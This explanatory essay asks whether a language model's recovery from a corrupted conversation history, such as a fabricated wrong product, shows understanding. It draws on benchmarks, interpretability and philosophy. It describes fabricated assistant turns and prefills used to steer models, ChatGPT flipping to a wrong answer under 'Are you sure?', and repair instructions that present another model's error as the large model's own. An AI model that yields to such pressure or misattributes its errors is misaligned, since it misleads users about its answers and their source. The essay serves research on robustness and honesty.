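# Does recovering from a corrupted conversation history show that a language model understands?

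## What a corrupted conversation history is and what counts as recovery

A large language model is a neural network whose basic task is to estimate what comes next in a text. Companies make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training these models further on dialogues. To produce a reply, the model takes in the conversation history, a transcript of everything the user and the assistant have written so far, and continues it.

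That transcript can be wrong. The model may have made a mistake in an earlier turn, the user may have asserted something false, or a developer may have inserted a sentence under the assistant's name that the model never produced. A corrupted history is one whose errors, inserted text or altered turns would mislead a reader who took it at face value. Models often build on the error, but sometimes they recover, meaning they give the answer that a sound history would have led to.

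According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the field "remains deeply divided" on whether a language model understands what it reads and writes. Whether recovery is evidence of understanding is one fairly tractable part of that dispute. Recovery is attractive as a test case because the corrupted history and the truth support different replies, so the model's reply gives at least some sign of which one determined it.

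### How a chat model reads a conversation

Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a software library that runs language models, explains that all such models, chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Software stores a chat as a list of messages, each with content and a role (user, assistant, or "system" for the developer's standing instructions). A template then turns the list into one sequence, usually with control tokens between messages to mark whose turn is starting. Each model's markers depend on how it was trained. Two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral 7B, use different markers, and both would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. For many models, the template ends by adding the marker that opens an assistant turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

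The reply then comes one token at a time. Write *h* for the whole transcript as tokens and *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ for the tokens of the reply. Its probability is

P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ | *h*) = P(*y*₁ | *h*) × P(*y*₂ | *h*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₘ | *h*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

At each step, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling rule picks one, and that token is added to the text used for the next step. The role labels are tokens in *h*, and the network receives no separate record of who actually wrote what. So if two transcripts match token for token, the probabilities for the next reply are the same, even if the model made a mistake in one and a stranger typed that mistake into the other.

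The model also has no separate memory of writing the earlier turns. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes three kinds of memory that people often confuse. Parametric memory is what training has encoded in the network's weights, which stay fixed during use. Contextual memory is the current input, including the conversation history. External memory (logs, user profiles, databases) is held by the product around the model and reaches the model only when software copies some of it into the input. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless" and shows how to build a past conversation by hand, using a knock-knock joke in which the developer supplies the assistant's "Who's there?". OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, which saves the developer from resending the transcript, but this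 doesn't give the model another memory, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input with every new request.

Anyone who controls the transcript can therefore attribute text to the model that it didn't write. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's. "Assistant turn" thus means any text under the assistant's label in the transcript, whoever wrote it.

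A prefill is a more intrusive kind of editing, in which someone else writes the start of the assistant turn and the model must continue from it. Developers mostly use prefills for routine purposes. In Anthropic's example, the prefill for a multiple-choice question ends just after an opening bracket, so that the next thing Claude writes is the letter of the answer. Hugging Face's software can also prefill the separate field in which some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic now accepts prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for all others, although developers can still fabricate a complete earlier turn. Experiments that interrupt a model in the middle of its own answer therefore rely heavily on open models and older closed ones.

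### A wrong product, and five ways to corrupt a history

Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24, and the next assistant turn reads "17 × 24 = 428". The correct product is 408. The user then asks the assistant to add 10. A model that follows the history outputs 438, and a model that recovers outputs 418.

The addition that gives 438 is correct, and the only error is the starting figure, 428. The right figure, 408, appears nowhere in the transcript. In Lin's terms, 428 comes from contextual memory, while the model has to use its weights to calculate 408 afresh from the two factors in the user's question.

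The same example can carry each of the main kinds of corruption:

| Kind of corruption | What the transcript contains |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong answer in an assistant turn | Under the assistant's label: "17 × 24 = 428" |
| False claim by the user | Under the user's label: "17 × 24 is 428. What is 10 more?" |
| Error inside the reasoning | "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 88, so 17 × 24 = 340 + 88 = 428" |
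| Turn written by another model | A second model's answer, right or wrong, under the first model's label |
| Garbled text | "17 × 24 = 4#8", or stray markup in the middle of the turn |

The first two rows can contain the same words under different labels. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses matched pairs of transcripts built this way. The user asks for 1 + 1, and the sentence "The answer is 3" appears either in the assistant turn or at the end of the user's message, with the rest of the content unchanged. Any difference in the replies then comes from the sentence's role label or from its place in the sequence of turns, which changes with the label.

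An error inside the reasoning is harder to see from the last line. In the third row, the last line correctly adds 340 and 88 to get 428, but the step before it gives 17 × 4 as 88 instead of 68. Tsui's harder test sets consist of cases like this. For one, he had GPT-4.1 insert reasoning errors into multi-step solutions to mathematics problems, and had a second model confirm that each error led to a wrong final answer. For another, he selected solutions in which a language model had made its own mistakes.

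A turn written by another model may contain no mistake. If the substituted turn reads "17 × 24 = 408", which is correct, the model has no wrong answer to recover from and can be misled only about who wrote the turn. This substitution therefore tests only whether the model can tell that it didn't write the words. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests this by taking fixed conversations and replacing an original assistant turn with one from a different source.

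Garbling tends to happen by accident. Wang and colleagues found a case in their own test pipeline, where reloading saved messages inserted markup tags into GPT-5.2's assistant turns. The tags were visible only in the raw requests.

The model should follow some changes to a history. If the user writes "for this puzzle, take 17 × 24 to be 428", then 438 is the right answer and 418 ignores the instruction. If the user writes "sorry, I meant 18 × 24", the model should drop the old product. A model that always fell back on its first answer would do well on corrupted histories but miss legitimate updates like these in conversation. The wording of the request also affects which answers are acceptable. "10 more than that" could, on a pedantic reading, mean 10 more than whatever number the assistant gave, which makes 438 defensible. An experimenter can avoid this ambiguity by asking for "17 × 24,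 plus 10".

### What recovery looks like

To judge recovery, an evaluator must first establish what the model would have done with a sound history. For the multiplication, the evaluator can easily do this by asking for 17 × 24, plus 10, in a fresh conversation and checking that the model answers 418. If the model can't do the calculation there, its answer of 438 in the corrupted conversation is not evidence of how it treats a history.

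Where no answer is correct, the baseline is the choice the model consistently makes. Wang and colleagues asked models about trivial preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games, in seven wordings, and kept only the questions on which a model made the same choice every time. In one condition, they then inserted an assistant turn that argued for the other option and had the user ask for one final answer. A model that goes back to indie games after the inserted argument for blockbusters has recovered in the same sense as a model that answers 418.

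A right final answer is the easiest outcome to score, but it gives the least evidence of how the model got there. In an explicit correction, the model names the error and replaces it, as in "17 × 24 is 408, not 428, so 10 more is 418." In a silent return, the model gives 418, or its usual preference, without mentioning that anything was wrong. In a disavowal, the model denies having written the earlier responses. Wang and colleagues give an example, which they describe as cherry-picked, from a conversation in which the assistant turns contain cheerful admissions of fraud. When the user asked Claude Opus 4.5 to continue, it refused and wrote that the earlier responses were "not things I would actually say".

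Neither a disavowal nor an explicit correction guarantees the right final answer. A model can disavow the line containing 428 and still answer 438. It can also write "Wait", the most common correction marker (a word that often introduces a correction), and then replace 428 with 448. Conversely, a model can answer 418 and still, if the user asks, claim the faulty line as its own. This is why Wang and colleagues score detection (reporting that something in the history is foreign) separately from resistance (moving away from the direction the inserted text suggests). Resistance is also broader than recovery. An answer of 458 counts as resistance but is still wrong, and in the preference questions, so does a reply that only hedges away from the inserted view.

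### Two explanations of the same answer

Suppose the model answers 418. One explanation, the understanding hypothesis, is that the reply depended on what the earlier line claims and on that claim being false. Under this hypothesis, the model used 17 × 24 somewhere in its computation, and it didn't use 428 because 428 is not the product.

The rival explanation is that the reply depended on features of the text unrelated to whether the text is correct, such as an unfamiliar style, a stray tag, or a point in the dialogue where the training examples usually contained a correction. A rule that responds to wording, style, format or position in this way is a surface heuristic. The rival explanation also covers trained habits, such as double-checking whenever a user returns to a sum, or reverting to a default answer whatever the history contains.

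Both explanations fit the 418 example, but a test that separates the error from the stylistic cue can distinguish them. The test presents the true figure, 408, in the odd style and the false 428 in the model's usual style. A model that responds to the content will accept 408 and reject 428, and one that goes by style will do the opposite.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, to argue that shallow heuristics and more principled mechanisms coexist in the same model. On their account, the useful question is which kind of mechanism handles a given task. A model might well recognize 428 as wrong by redoing the multiplication, but recognize a foreign turn by its punctuation.

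Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, trace much of the dispute over whether language models understand to two definitions of "understanding". A system functionally understands a task if it performs the task at least as well as a human expert. It consciously understands the task if it also has subjective experience. Goldstein and Stanovsky imagine a chatbot, Z, that excels at every test anyone could devise but seemingly experiences nothing. Whether a reader thinks Z understands shows which definition the reader holds.

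Goldstein and Stanovsky's functional definition needs some sharpening for corrupted histories. A model could score well on a few hundred transcripts by relying on a cue that happens to accompany the errors in that collection. They can dismiss this worry for Z, because a spurious cue must fail on some test and they stipulate that Z passes every test. Real models have no such guarantee. Functional understanding therefore has to mean responding to what a text says and to whether it is correct, across changes of wording, role and format. This is close to Lin's notion of functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks.

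Some stronger senses of understanding require experience. Others require intention. Goldstein and Stanovsky quote an argument by Bender and colleagues that human speakers mean to convey something and form a picture of what their listeners think. Still others require a link between words and the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* retells Harnad's comparison with a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Searle's Chinese room and Block's giant lookup table are the classic attempts to show that right answers alone are not enough for understanding.

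Experiments on recovery bear directly only on the functional sense. An experimenter alters the transcript and records the reply, or in some cases examines activity inside the network, to learn whether the reply depends on the content of the history. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, credits these systems with "quasi-beliefs", states that play the part of beliefs in explaining behaviour. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that behavioural tests can establish quasi-beliefs without settling whether they are genuine beliefs. It adds a difficulty peculiar to language models: developers train them to reproduce the patterns of human conversation. In conversation, people deny having said things and correct each other's arithmetic. A model trained on such exchanges could produce the same sentences with or without any experience behind them,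 so even a perfect record on corrupted histories would not show whether the model felt that something was wrong or intended to correct the user.

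## The argument that recovery shows understanding

The case for the understanding hypothesis has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that only continues patterns in text would continue an error in its history.
2. Some language models do not continue the error. They give the answer that a sound history would have led to.
3. To tell that a text is wrong, a system must grasp what the text says and how things are.
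4. So these models grasp what the text says and how things are.

In the multiplication example, the model reads "17 × 24 = 428" but still answers 418 when the user asks for 10 more than the product. According to this argument, the model could do this only if it understood the claim that the product is 428 and knew that the correct product is 408.

Premise 2 is about the model's reply and premise 3 is about telling that a text is wrong, which leaves a gap between them. A model could give the right reply without recognizing the error. For example, it might ignore all assistant turns and work only from the user's question. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the model abandoned the error because it registered the text as wrong. This causal premise is the hardest to establish, since the model could give the right final answer even if the premise were false.

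Premise 2 is the least controversial. Experimenters can measure how often a model recovers and record which errors it recovers from, as long as they first check how it responds to an uncorrupted history. Premises 1 and 3 need more argument.

### Would a system that continues patterns continue the error?

Whether premise 1 holds depends on which patterns the system extends. Some mechanisms extend only the patterns in the transcript. Beckmann and Queloz describe one called an induction head, a small circuit that completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" occurs early in a text and "Michael" occurs again later, the circuit raises the probability of "Jordan", and it does the same for strings of random tokens. After "17 × 24 = 428", a second "17 × 24 =" would lead it to favour 428, whatever the true product is. Premise 1 holds for a system made only of such mechanisms.

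But a language model also learns patterns from its training text, which includes people correcting their own mistakes. A system could continue this pattern by writing "sorry, that should be" and then a different number. It would still need some way to get 408, but rejecting 428 would itself continue a pattern. In this wider sense of "pattern", premise 1 is false.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has put forward what amounts to a quantitative version of premise 1. He argues that errors compound in any model that writes one token at a time and conditions each token on its own earlier output. Let *e* be the probability that a given step leaves the set of correct answers. The chance that *n* steps in a row are all correct is then

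P(no error in *n* steps) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

For *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For *n* = 500, it is below 1%. A lower error rate only slows the decline. The chance halves about every 70 tokens when *e* is 0.01 and about every 700 when *e* is 0.001.

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether the formula describes real models. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the formula's three assumptions: that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that a text never recovers from an error.

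The first assumption is doubtful because tokens differ greatly in difficulty. Once a model has written "17 × 24", the equals sign is almost certain, but the digits after it are not. The second assumption can have a large effect on the result. Suppose half of all conversations are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with an error rate of 2% per step. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance of 100 correct steps rises from about 37% to about 57% because the errors are concentrated in the hard conversations.

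Most replies to LeCun concentrate on the third assumption. A text that contains an error can still end with a correct answer. A model that writes out its reasoning can write a wrong intermediate result, then check it and replace it, so the probability of a correct final answer falls and then rises again. Models also receive new information as they go along, such as a user's objection or the output of a program they have run.

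A stronger version of the argument on LeCun's side draws on imitation learning, in which a system is trained to copy an expert's behaviour. A system that has seen only correct behaviour has no examples of what to do after a mistake. Published chess analysis, for instance, rarely claims that a queen has been captured when it is still on the board. A model that makes this slip in its own analysis faces a situation its training didn't cover, and it may treat the capture as a fact. The usual reply is that ordinary writing in the training text contains plenty of small slips followed by corrections, and that developers can add examples of models' own errors followed by the right continuation.

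This reply counters LeCun's argument, but it also weakens premise 1. If models recover because they have seen many corrections, then a system that continues patterns can recover.

### Adding a chance of return

Miranda proposes replacing the third assumption with a two-state model and testing which version fits real systems better. At each step the text is either on track or off track. If it is on track, it goes off with probability *e*. If it is off track, it returns with probability *r*. Write *p*ₜ for the chance of being on track after *t* steps. Then

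*p*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *e*)*p*ₜ + *r*(1 − *p*ₜ)

The first term covers texts that were on track and stayed there, and the second covers texts that were off track and came back. With *r* = 0 and a correct start, this reduces to LeCun's formula. With any positive *r*, the chance settles at a value *p* where departures and returns balance:

*ep* = *r*(1 − *p*), so *p* = *r*/(*e* + *r*)

If the text goes off track with probability *e* = 0.01 at each step on track, and returns with probability *r* = 0.1 at each step off track, then in the long run it is on track for 0.1/0.11, or about 91%, of steps. This is because stretches on track last 100 steps on average and stretches off track last 10.

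With *e* fixed at 0.01, the results for different values of *r* are:

| Chance of return per step (*r*) | On track after 100 steps | On track in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 39% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 57% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 91% |

The chance of a run with no errors is still 37% in every row. Recovery changes where the text ends up but leaves the earlier mistake in place. That is enough for a conversation, where a later sentence can override an earlier one. But every line of a formal proof has to be valid, so the system must also be able to delete the bad line and try again.

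The model is too simple in at least one respect, because it treats *r* as a constant. Language models often make more errors after reading their own, which would make a return less likely the longer they have been off track. The model still shows that LeCun's exponential decline depends on setting *r* to zero.

The derivation does not specify how the return happens. Miranda's example of a source of recovery is a verifier such as the type-checker in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When the type-checker marks a step as invalid, the system can back up and generate another. The type-checker applies formal rules, which does not require understanding what the theorem is about or why anyone would want to prove it.

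A process that never looks for errors can still have a positive recovery rate *r*. At every step, a program could have a one-in-ten chance of deleting the assistant's turns, correct or not, and sending the user's original question to a pocket calculator. Errors would then last 10 steps on average, which gives *r* = 0.1. A reader who caught the mistake by understanding it could have the same rate. A high recovery rate therefore refutes the claim that errors are irreversible, but it doesn't show whether comprehension, a checking rule or a blind restart reversed them.

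### What it takes to tell that a text is wrong

Philosophers who treat the handling of mistakes as a mark of mind support premise 3. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) observed that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet nobody calls them intelligent. They meet a standard without applying it, whereas a person who acts with care or skill applies the standard and is "ready to detect and correct lapses".

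A model that replaces 428 with 408 has corrected a lapse, but Ryle asks for readiness, which concerns what someone would do in a range of situations. One performance can't establish it. In Ryle's own example, also a multiplication, one boy gives the correct answer by rote while thinking about cricket, and another gives the same answer by thinking about the problem.

Ryle distinguished skill from luck by looking at other performances. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye, Ryle would check whether he can do it again, or come close, when the wind strengthens and the target moves, and whether he can advise the man next to him. Spectators attribute a drunkard's brilliant chess move to luck when most of his other moves break the rules, he wouldn't applaud the same move by another player, and he can't explain it. One could test recovery in a similar way by checking whether the model rejects 428 in a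 different wording and under the user's label, whether it accepts 408 when the history is right, and whether it can show where the faulty calculation went wrong.

Ryle also distinguished intelligent capacities from habits. Drill, such as teaching a recruit to slope arms, instils habits, and each exercise of a habit repeats the one before. Training develops judgement, so what happened in earlier performances changes later ones. A model that writes "Wait" at certain points because developers rewarded it for doing so may have only a drilled habit. Ryle's distinction is hard to apply to a model, though. Its weights stay fixed during use, so it carries no lesson from one conversation to the next. Within a conversation, each reply does depend on earlier turns, but that dependence also leads the model to pick up errors from them.

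Ryle's standard doesn't require a separate inner act of noticing the mistake. He rejected the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. A person can consider a rule intelligently or stupidly, so considering it intelligently would require an earlier act of consideration, and so on without end. A silent return to 418 could therefore be as intelligent as an explicit correction, provided that the model's other performances support that judgment.

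Davidson, another philosopher, set a stricter condition. In "Rational Animals", he argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of a belief, meaning a state that can be true or false. He used surprise as an example. Suppose he believes that there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. To be surprised, he has to be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he has now found, and so believe that his earlier belief was false. Simply ceasing to believe in the coin isn't enough. In "The Emergence of Thought", he made a similar point about concepts. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees and snakes, but to have the concept of a cat, a creature must understand what it would be to mistake something else for a cat.

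Giving 408 where the transcript has 428 is comparable to no longer believing in the coin. Davidson's standard also requires the model to treat 428 as a claim that the facts contradict. The sentence "17 × 24 is 408, not 428" expresses that contrast, but a model might have learned only the wording. Davidson remarked that one could train a mouse with suitable vocal cords to say "cheese", but that the word would have no meaning when the mouse said it. If a developer wrote the faulty turn, the model never produced 428, so it has no earlier belief to find false and can at most judge that the text is false.

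Successful steering doesn't meet Davidson's standard either. He imagined an observer who explains a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an airplane and believes its movements will achieve this. The observer may have no better explanation but is still wrong, because the desires and beliefs of the missile's builders explain its movements. One could explain a model's corrections in the same way, since its developers wanted correct answers and trained it to give them. The comparison is only partly fair, because Davidson also relied on the missile's lack of the rich range of behaviour that a thinking creature must have, and a chat model's linguistic behaviour is far more varied than a missile's flight.

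Davidson held that linguistic communication is enough to show that a creature grasps the difference between what someone believes and what is true. By communication he meant two creatures interpreting each other while responding to a world they share, and whether a language model does this is part of the dispute. Davidson admitted that he didn't know how to prove that communication is the only route to the idea of objective truth. His standard also denies beliefs to dogs, which many readers will take as a reason to reject it. A model could fail to meet his standard and still have understanding in the functional sense.

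The philosopher Mark Bickhard argued that a system can represent something only if it can be wrong and can detect its own error. A broken thermometer gives a reading that its user can recognize as wrong, but nothing in the thermometer registers a mistake. On Bickhard's account, a system represents the world by anticipating how its interactions with it will go. A frog that flicks its tongue at a pebble anticipates food and doesn't get it, so the frog can detect the error, as can a biologist watching it.

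Of the three accounts, Bickhard's comes closest to the causal premise missing from the original argument. For a model to detect the error in his sense, its computation would have to contain both the figure from the transcript and something that conflicts with it, and the conflict would have to affect the reply. A model that answers 418 because it never used the assistant's line has avoided the error without detecting it. Even a model that detects a conflict may not fully meet his account, because he traced the difference between success and failure to the activity by which a living system maintains itself. A frog that keeps swallowing pebbles will starve, but nothing comparable happens to a model that leaves 428 uncorrected.

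### Which kind of understanding recovery could reveal

The word "grasp" in the conclusion covers several abilities. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three varieties of understanding and connect each to a kind of mechanism inside the network. They don't discuss corrupted histories, but their distinctions help show what a recovery could be evidence of.

Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing. A model does this through a feature, an internal representation that becomes active whenever the thing comes up. Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across different descriptions, languages and images. When they set its activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated statements that it was the bridge, which showed that the feature causally influenced the output.

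State-of-the-world understanding means connecting features into facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and can also involve tracking changes. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. It produced legal moves even in branches of the game that the researchers had withheld from training. They could tell from its internal activity whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they altered this internal record, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one.

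Principled understanding means having a rule that unifies many facts. Researchers trained a small network on addition that wraps around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. The network first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. By then it had developed a circuit that treats numbers as rotations around a circle and adds the angles.

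Recovery alone is little evidence of conceptual understanding. A model needs conceptual understanding to recognize that "17 × 24" and "seventeen times twenty-four" are the same problem, but it could recognize this and still copy the wrong answer, 428, from the transcript. Recovery bears most directly on state-of-the-world understanding when the error is factual, as when an assistant turn places the Golden Gate Bridge in Los Angeles. To recover, the model has to use the connection stored in its weights instead of the one in the transcript. For an arithmetical error, the relevant kind is principled understanding, although a model might also have memorized that 17 × 24 is 408. An experimenter can make memorization less likely by using larger numbers.

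Othello-GPT is an imperfect parallel to recovery from a corrupted history. Its internal board follows from the moves in the transcript, so the experiments show that a model can work out what a history implies. To recover, a model must also set aside part of what the history implies because it conflicts with something else. A model could carry a false statement forward precisely because it tracks the state of the conversation well.

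Beckmann and Queloz describe a mix of shallow and principled mechanisms, which complicates all three varieties because several mechanisms can work on the same task in parallel. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined a mechanism that put the sum somewhere around 92 with others that fixed its last digits. Such partial checks could expose some errors in a history and miss others. If the transcript gave 17 × 24 as 427, checking the last digit would be enough to reject it, since 7 × 4 ends in 8. But 428 would pass the same check, and a rough estimate would hardly distinguish it from the correct answer, 408. A model can thus detect that 427 is wrong without knowing the product, so some cases of detection require less than premise 3 states.

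Because of this mixture, Beckmann and Queloz conclude that "even broad behavioral success cannot reveal" which kind of mechanism a model relies on. Ryle would have resisted this, since he thought that whether someone has a skill is a question about what they can do, not about hidden causes. His method works well for people partly because nobody can memorize millions of answers, so a schoolboy who multiplies correctly in enough new cases must be calculating. A language model can memorize so much that experimenters have to work much harder to find cases that are new to it, which makes evidence from inside the network more valuable.

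The mixture of mechanisms also makes failures hard to interpret. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies in which researchers found a circuit that correctly processes the logical form of an argument. But mechanisms that respond to how plausible the statements are can overwhelm this circuit, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. Similarly, a model that answers 438 may contain a circuit that correctly computes 408, but a stronger tendency to copy the figure in the transcript determines the answer.

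## How a system could recover without understanding

Because a network contains a mixture of mechanisms, its successes are as hard to interpret as its failures. A model that answers 408 after reading "17 × 24 = 428" may have multiplied 17 by 24, found that the result conflicts with 428 and used its own figure. But it could also reach 408 in at least five ways without detecting that 428 is false. It could fall back on a default answer, ignore the history, react to an odd style or format, produce a correction phrase learned in training, or follow a signal from the user that something went wrong. Each of these would cause errors in some other conversation, so an experimenter can test for it.

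### Answers that never depended on the error

A default answer is one that a model gives almost regardless of the text around the question. Training text probably contains the product of 17 and 24 many times, and the model may have memorized 408 so firmly that it still gives that answer when the conversation history contains 428. Its trivial preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, may be equally fixed.

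If recovery comes from defaults, the model should recover on familiar questions and fail on unfamiliar ones, including some it can work out in a fresh conversation. People also catch errors more easily in sums they know, so this pattern does little to distinguish defaults from understanding. Legitimate updates are a better test, because a model that relies on its default would answer 418 even after the user stipulated a product of 428. If the model had memorized a wrong product, say 398, it would use that figure even when the history contained the correct one.

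A model that ignores earlier assistant turns works only from what the user has written. If the user asks for "17 × 24, plus 10", the request contains everything the model needs to calculate 418. Unlike a default, this method works for numbers that the model has never seen multiplied, and it lets the model follow the user's stipulation. The method fails when an assistant turn contains something the model needs. Suppose the assistant has drawn 428 as a raffle number and the user asks for the number 10 higher. The right answer is 438, but a model that ignores assistant turns cannot work it out.

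Ignoring an old total can be sensible. A careful accountant may redo a sum without looking at the earlier total, so that it can't influence her. But unless she then compares the two totals, she won't discover that the first was wrong.

### Cues and phrases that prompt a correction

A model may distrust a line because of its odd style, before checking its content. Suppose the model normally sets out its calculations in full sentences, and someone inserts a bare "17 × 24 = 428". The change of style could make the model more likely to multiply again than to build on the line. If it then answers 408, the evaluator learns that it can multiply, which the fresh conversation had already shown, but not whether the error or the style prompted it to recalculate.

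Swapping the styles of the true and false figures should show whether a model relies on style, but the result is ambiguous when the correct 408 appears in the odd style. A model that recalculates because of the style will get 408 again and answer 418, the same answer it would give if it had accepted the line. The evaluator would have to look for signs of rechecking or ask the model about the line. The false 428 in the usual style is a clearer test, since a model that relies on style should let that error through.

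Producing correction phrases takes even less machinery. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program that could hold a kind of conversation in English. Key words in the user's sentence triggered rules that took the sentence apart, and other rules assembled a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Software Heritage's exhibition text *ELIZA* reprints an exchange in which the user reports that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time. The program answers "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". It only has to find "depressed" in a short list of words and insert it into a fixed sentence. A programmer could add a rule that responds to the word "wrong" with "I'm sorry, let me correct that", but ELIZA would still have no way of getting from 428 to 408.

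A language model that has picked up a habit of self-correction from its training text can also give a new number, and if it can multiply, that number may well be 408.

Such a habit can improve a model's accuracy even if the model never detects an error. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. It then writes "Wait" after half of its answers, chosen regardless of whether they are right, and gives a new answer that is correct 90% of the time. It fixes 45% of its errors and spoils 5% of its correct answers, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%. An evaluator who looked only at the improvement might conclude that the model had noticed its mistakes. If the model does notice them, it should write "Wait" more often after wrong answers than after right ones that look the same. Experiments on correction phrases can measure that difference.

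A system built for smartwatches shows how far developers can separate the wording of a correction from the judgement behind it. In *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with only 8 to 30 million parameters (adjustable numbers in the network) to write the first four to eight words of a reply on the device. A much larger model on a remote server then continues the sentence. The user has already started reading by then, so the larger model can't delete a bad opening and has to recover from it while the user watches.

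Cheng and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for these cases. Under the first, the large model must begin a new line with "Correction:", and under the second, it must treat the bad opening as a joke. The third requires a "HUMAN SELF-REPAIR pivot", a natural-sounding bridging sentence of at most 12 words that doesn't explain the mistake. In one example, the user asks what TFLite Micro is, and the small model begins by calling it a company. Under the self-repair instructions, the large model continues with "Wait, that's not right" and then writes that TFLite Micro is a machine learning framework. The small model made the mistake and the instructions specified the style of the repair, but a reader would think the writer had caught their own mistake. In another example, the large model's output blames its own circuits for an opening that it didn't write.

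The three versions of the TFLite Micro reply differ in tone but replace the same false claim with the same true one. The instructions therefore explain the wording but not how the large model detected a problem, since it still had to judge whether the opening needed correcting. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model, corrected 3.7% of the openings limited to four words, 8.4% of those limited to eight and 16.4% of those limited to sixteen. A very small model has more room to go wrong in a longer opening, so the increase suggests that the corrections responded to something in the text. But longer openings also contain more awkward phrasing for the large model to react to, and the figures don't show how many bad openings it left uncorrected.

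A convincing repair can also end in a new mistake. In one case, a user asked about the age of the Space Needle in Seattle, but the response opened with its size. The large model joked about the mix-up and then wrote that the tower, which opened in April 1962, was 63 years old in 2024, when it was at most 62. When Cheng and colleagues had 15 people rank the three styles, participants liked the natural self-repair best and the explicit correction least. A developer who trained a model on preferences like these would reward it for how a repair sounds.

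### The user's part in a repair

In the smartwatch system, the large model had to find the error itself, but in ordinary conversation the user often finds it. Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, studied this using conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that calls the ways speakers deal with trouble hearing or understanding each other "repair". They argue that taking part in communication doesn't require sharing thoughts with one's partner. A chatbot can therefore contribute useful turns even if only the human understands the conversation.

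Pütz and Esposito tested ChatGPT when it still ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. In one conversation, the user wrote "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." ChatGPT responded as if the violin had broken. They then tried different versions of the user's next message. When the user mentioned being left with small pieces of glass, ChatGPT switched to talking about a broken bottle without acknowledging its earlier mistake. When the user wrote that the bottle had broken, not the violin, it apologized and retold the accident correctly. When the user wrote only that "the other thing" had broken and left pieces of glass, it apologized again but described the bottle, rather than the violin, as having been dropped.

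Pütz and Esposito conclude that the successful repair was accidental and depended on the wording of the user's correction. A handful of conversations can't establish that, but the failure supports it. The words "pieces of glass" were enough to suggest a bottle without the first message. The system got wrong only who dropped what on what, the part that required going back to the first message.

In Pütz and Esposito's most striking case, the user asked whether 9791 is a prime number. It is, but ChatGPT said it wasn't because 97 × 101 = 9797, which is a different number. The user asked "Are you sure?", and ChatGPT apologized and answered that 9791 is prime. When the user asked whether it was now sure, it apologized again and went back to its first answer, citing the same irrelevant product. An evaluator who had stopped after the first challenge would have recorded a recovery. Pütz and Esposito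 add in a note that when they continued the conversation, ChatGPT returned to the right answer and kept it, and that on some topics further challenges could not make it give wrong answers. So the user's challenges strongly influenced ChatGPT's answers but didn't fully determine them.

In the multiplication example, a model that recovers this way would abandon 428 when the user asks "Are you sure?", but it would abandon 408 just as readily. If the user instead asked for 10 more without questioning 428, it would answer 438. People probably question wrong answers more often than right ones, so the question is some evidence of an error and a reason to recalculate. But a model that follows the content should keep 408 if it recalculates and gets 408 again.

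A test of recovery should therefore keep the user's last message neutral. Even then, the system could recover without understanding in the other four ways, and an experimenter who rules those out may still have missed a sixth. According to two well-known arguments in philosophy, no amount of good behaviour could be enough to show that a system understands.

### The Chinese room and the lookup table

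In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who doesn't know the language, matches the characters by shape, looks up the reply in the rulebook, and passes it out. The rulebook is so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because he would be running the program without understanding any Chinese.

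Recovery makes no difference to Searle's Chinese room argument. Suppose somebody adds a false answer to the notes of the earlier conversation. A good enough rulebook would cover that case too, and Searle would copy out the Chinese for "sorry, that was wrong" without knowing that he had apologized or that there had been a mistake.

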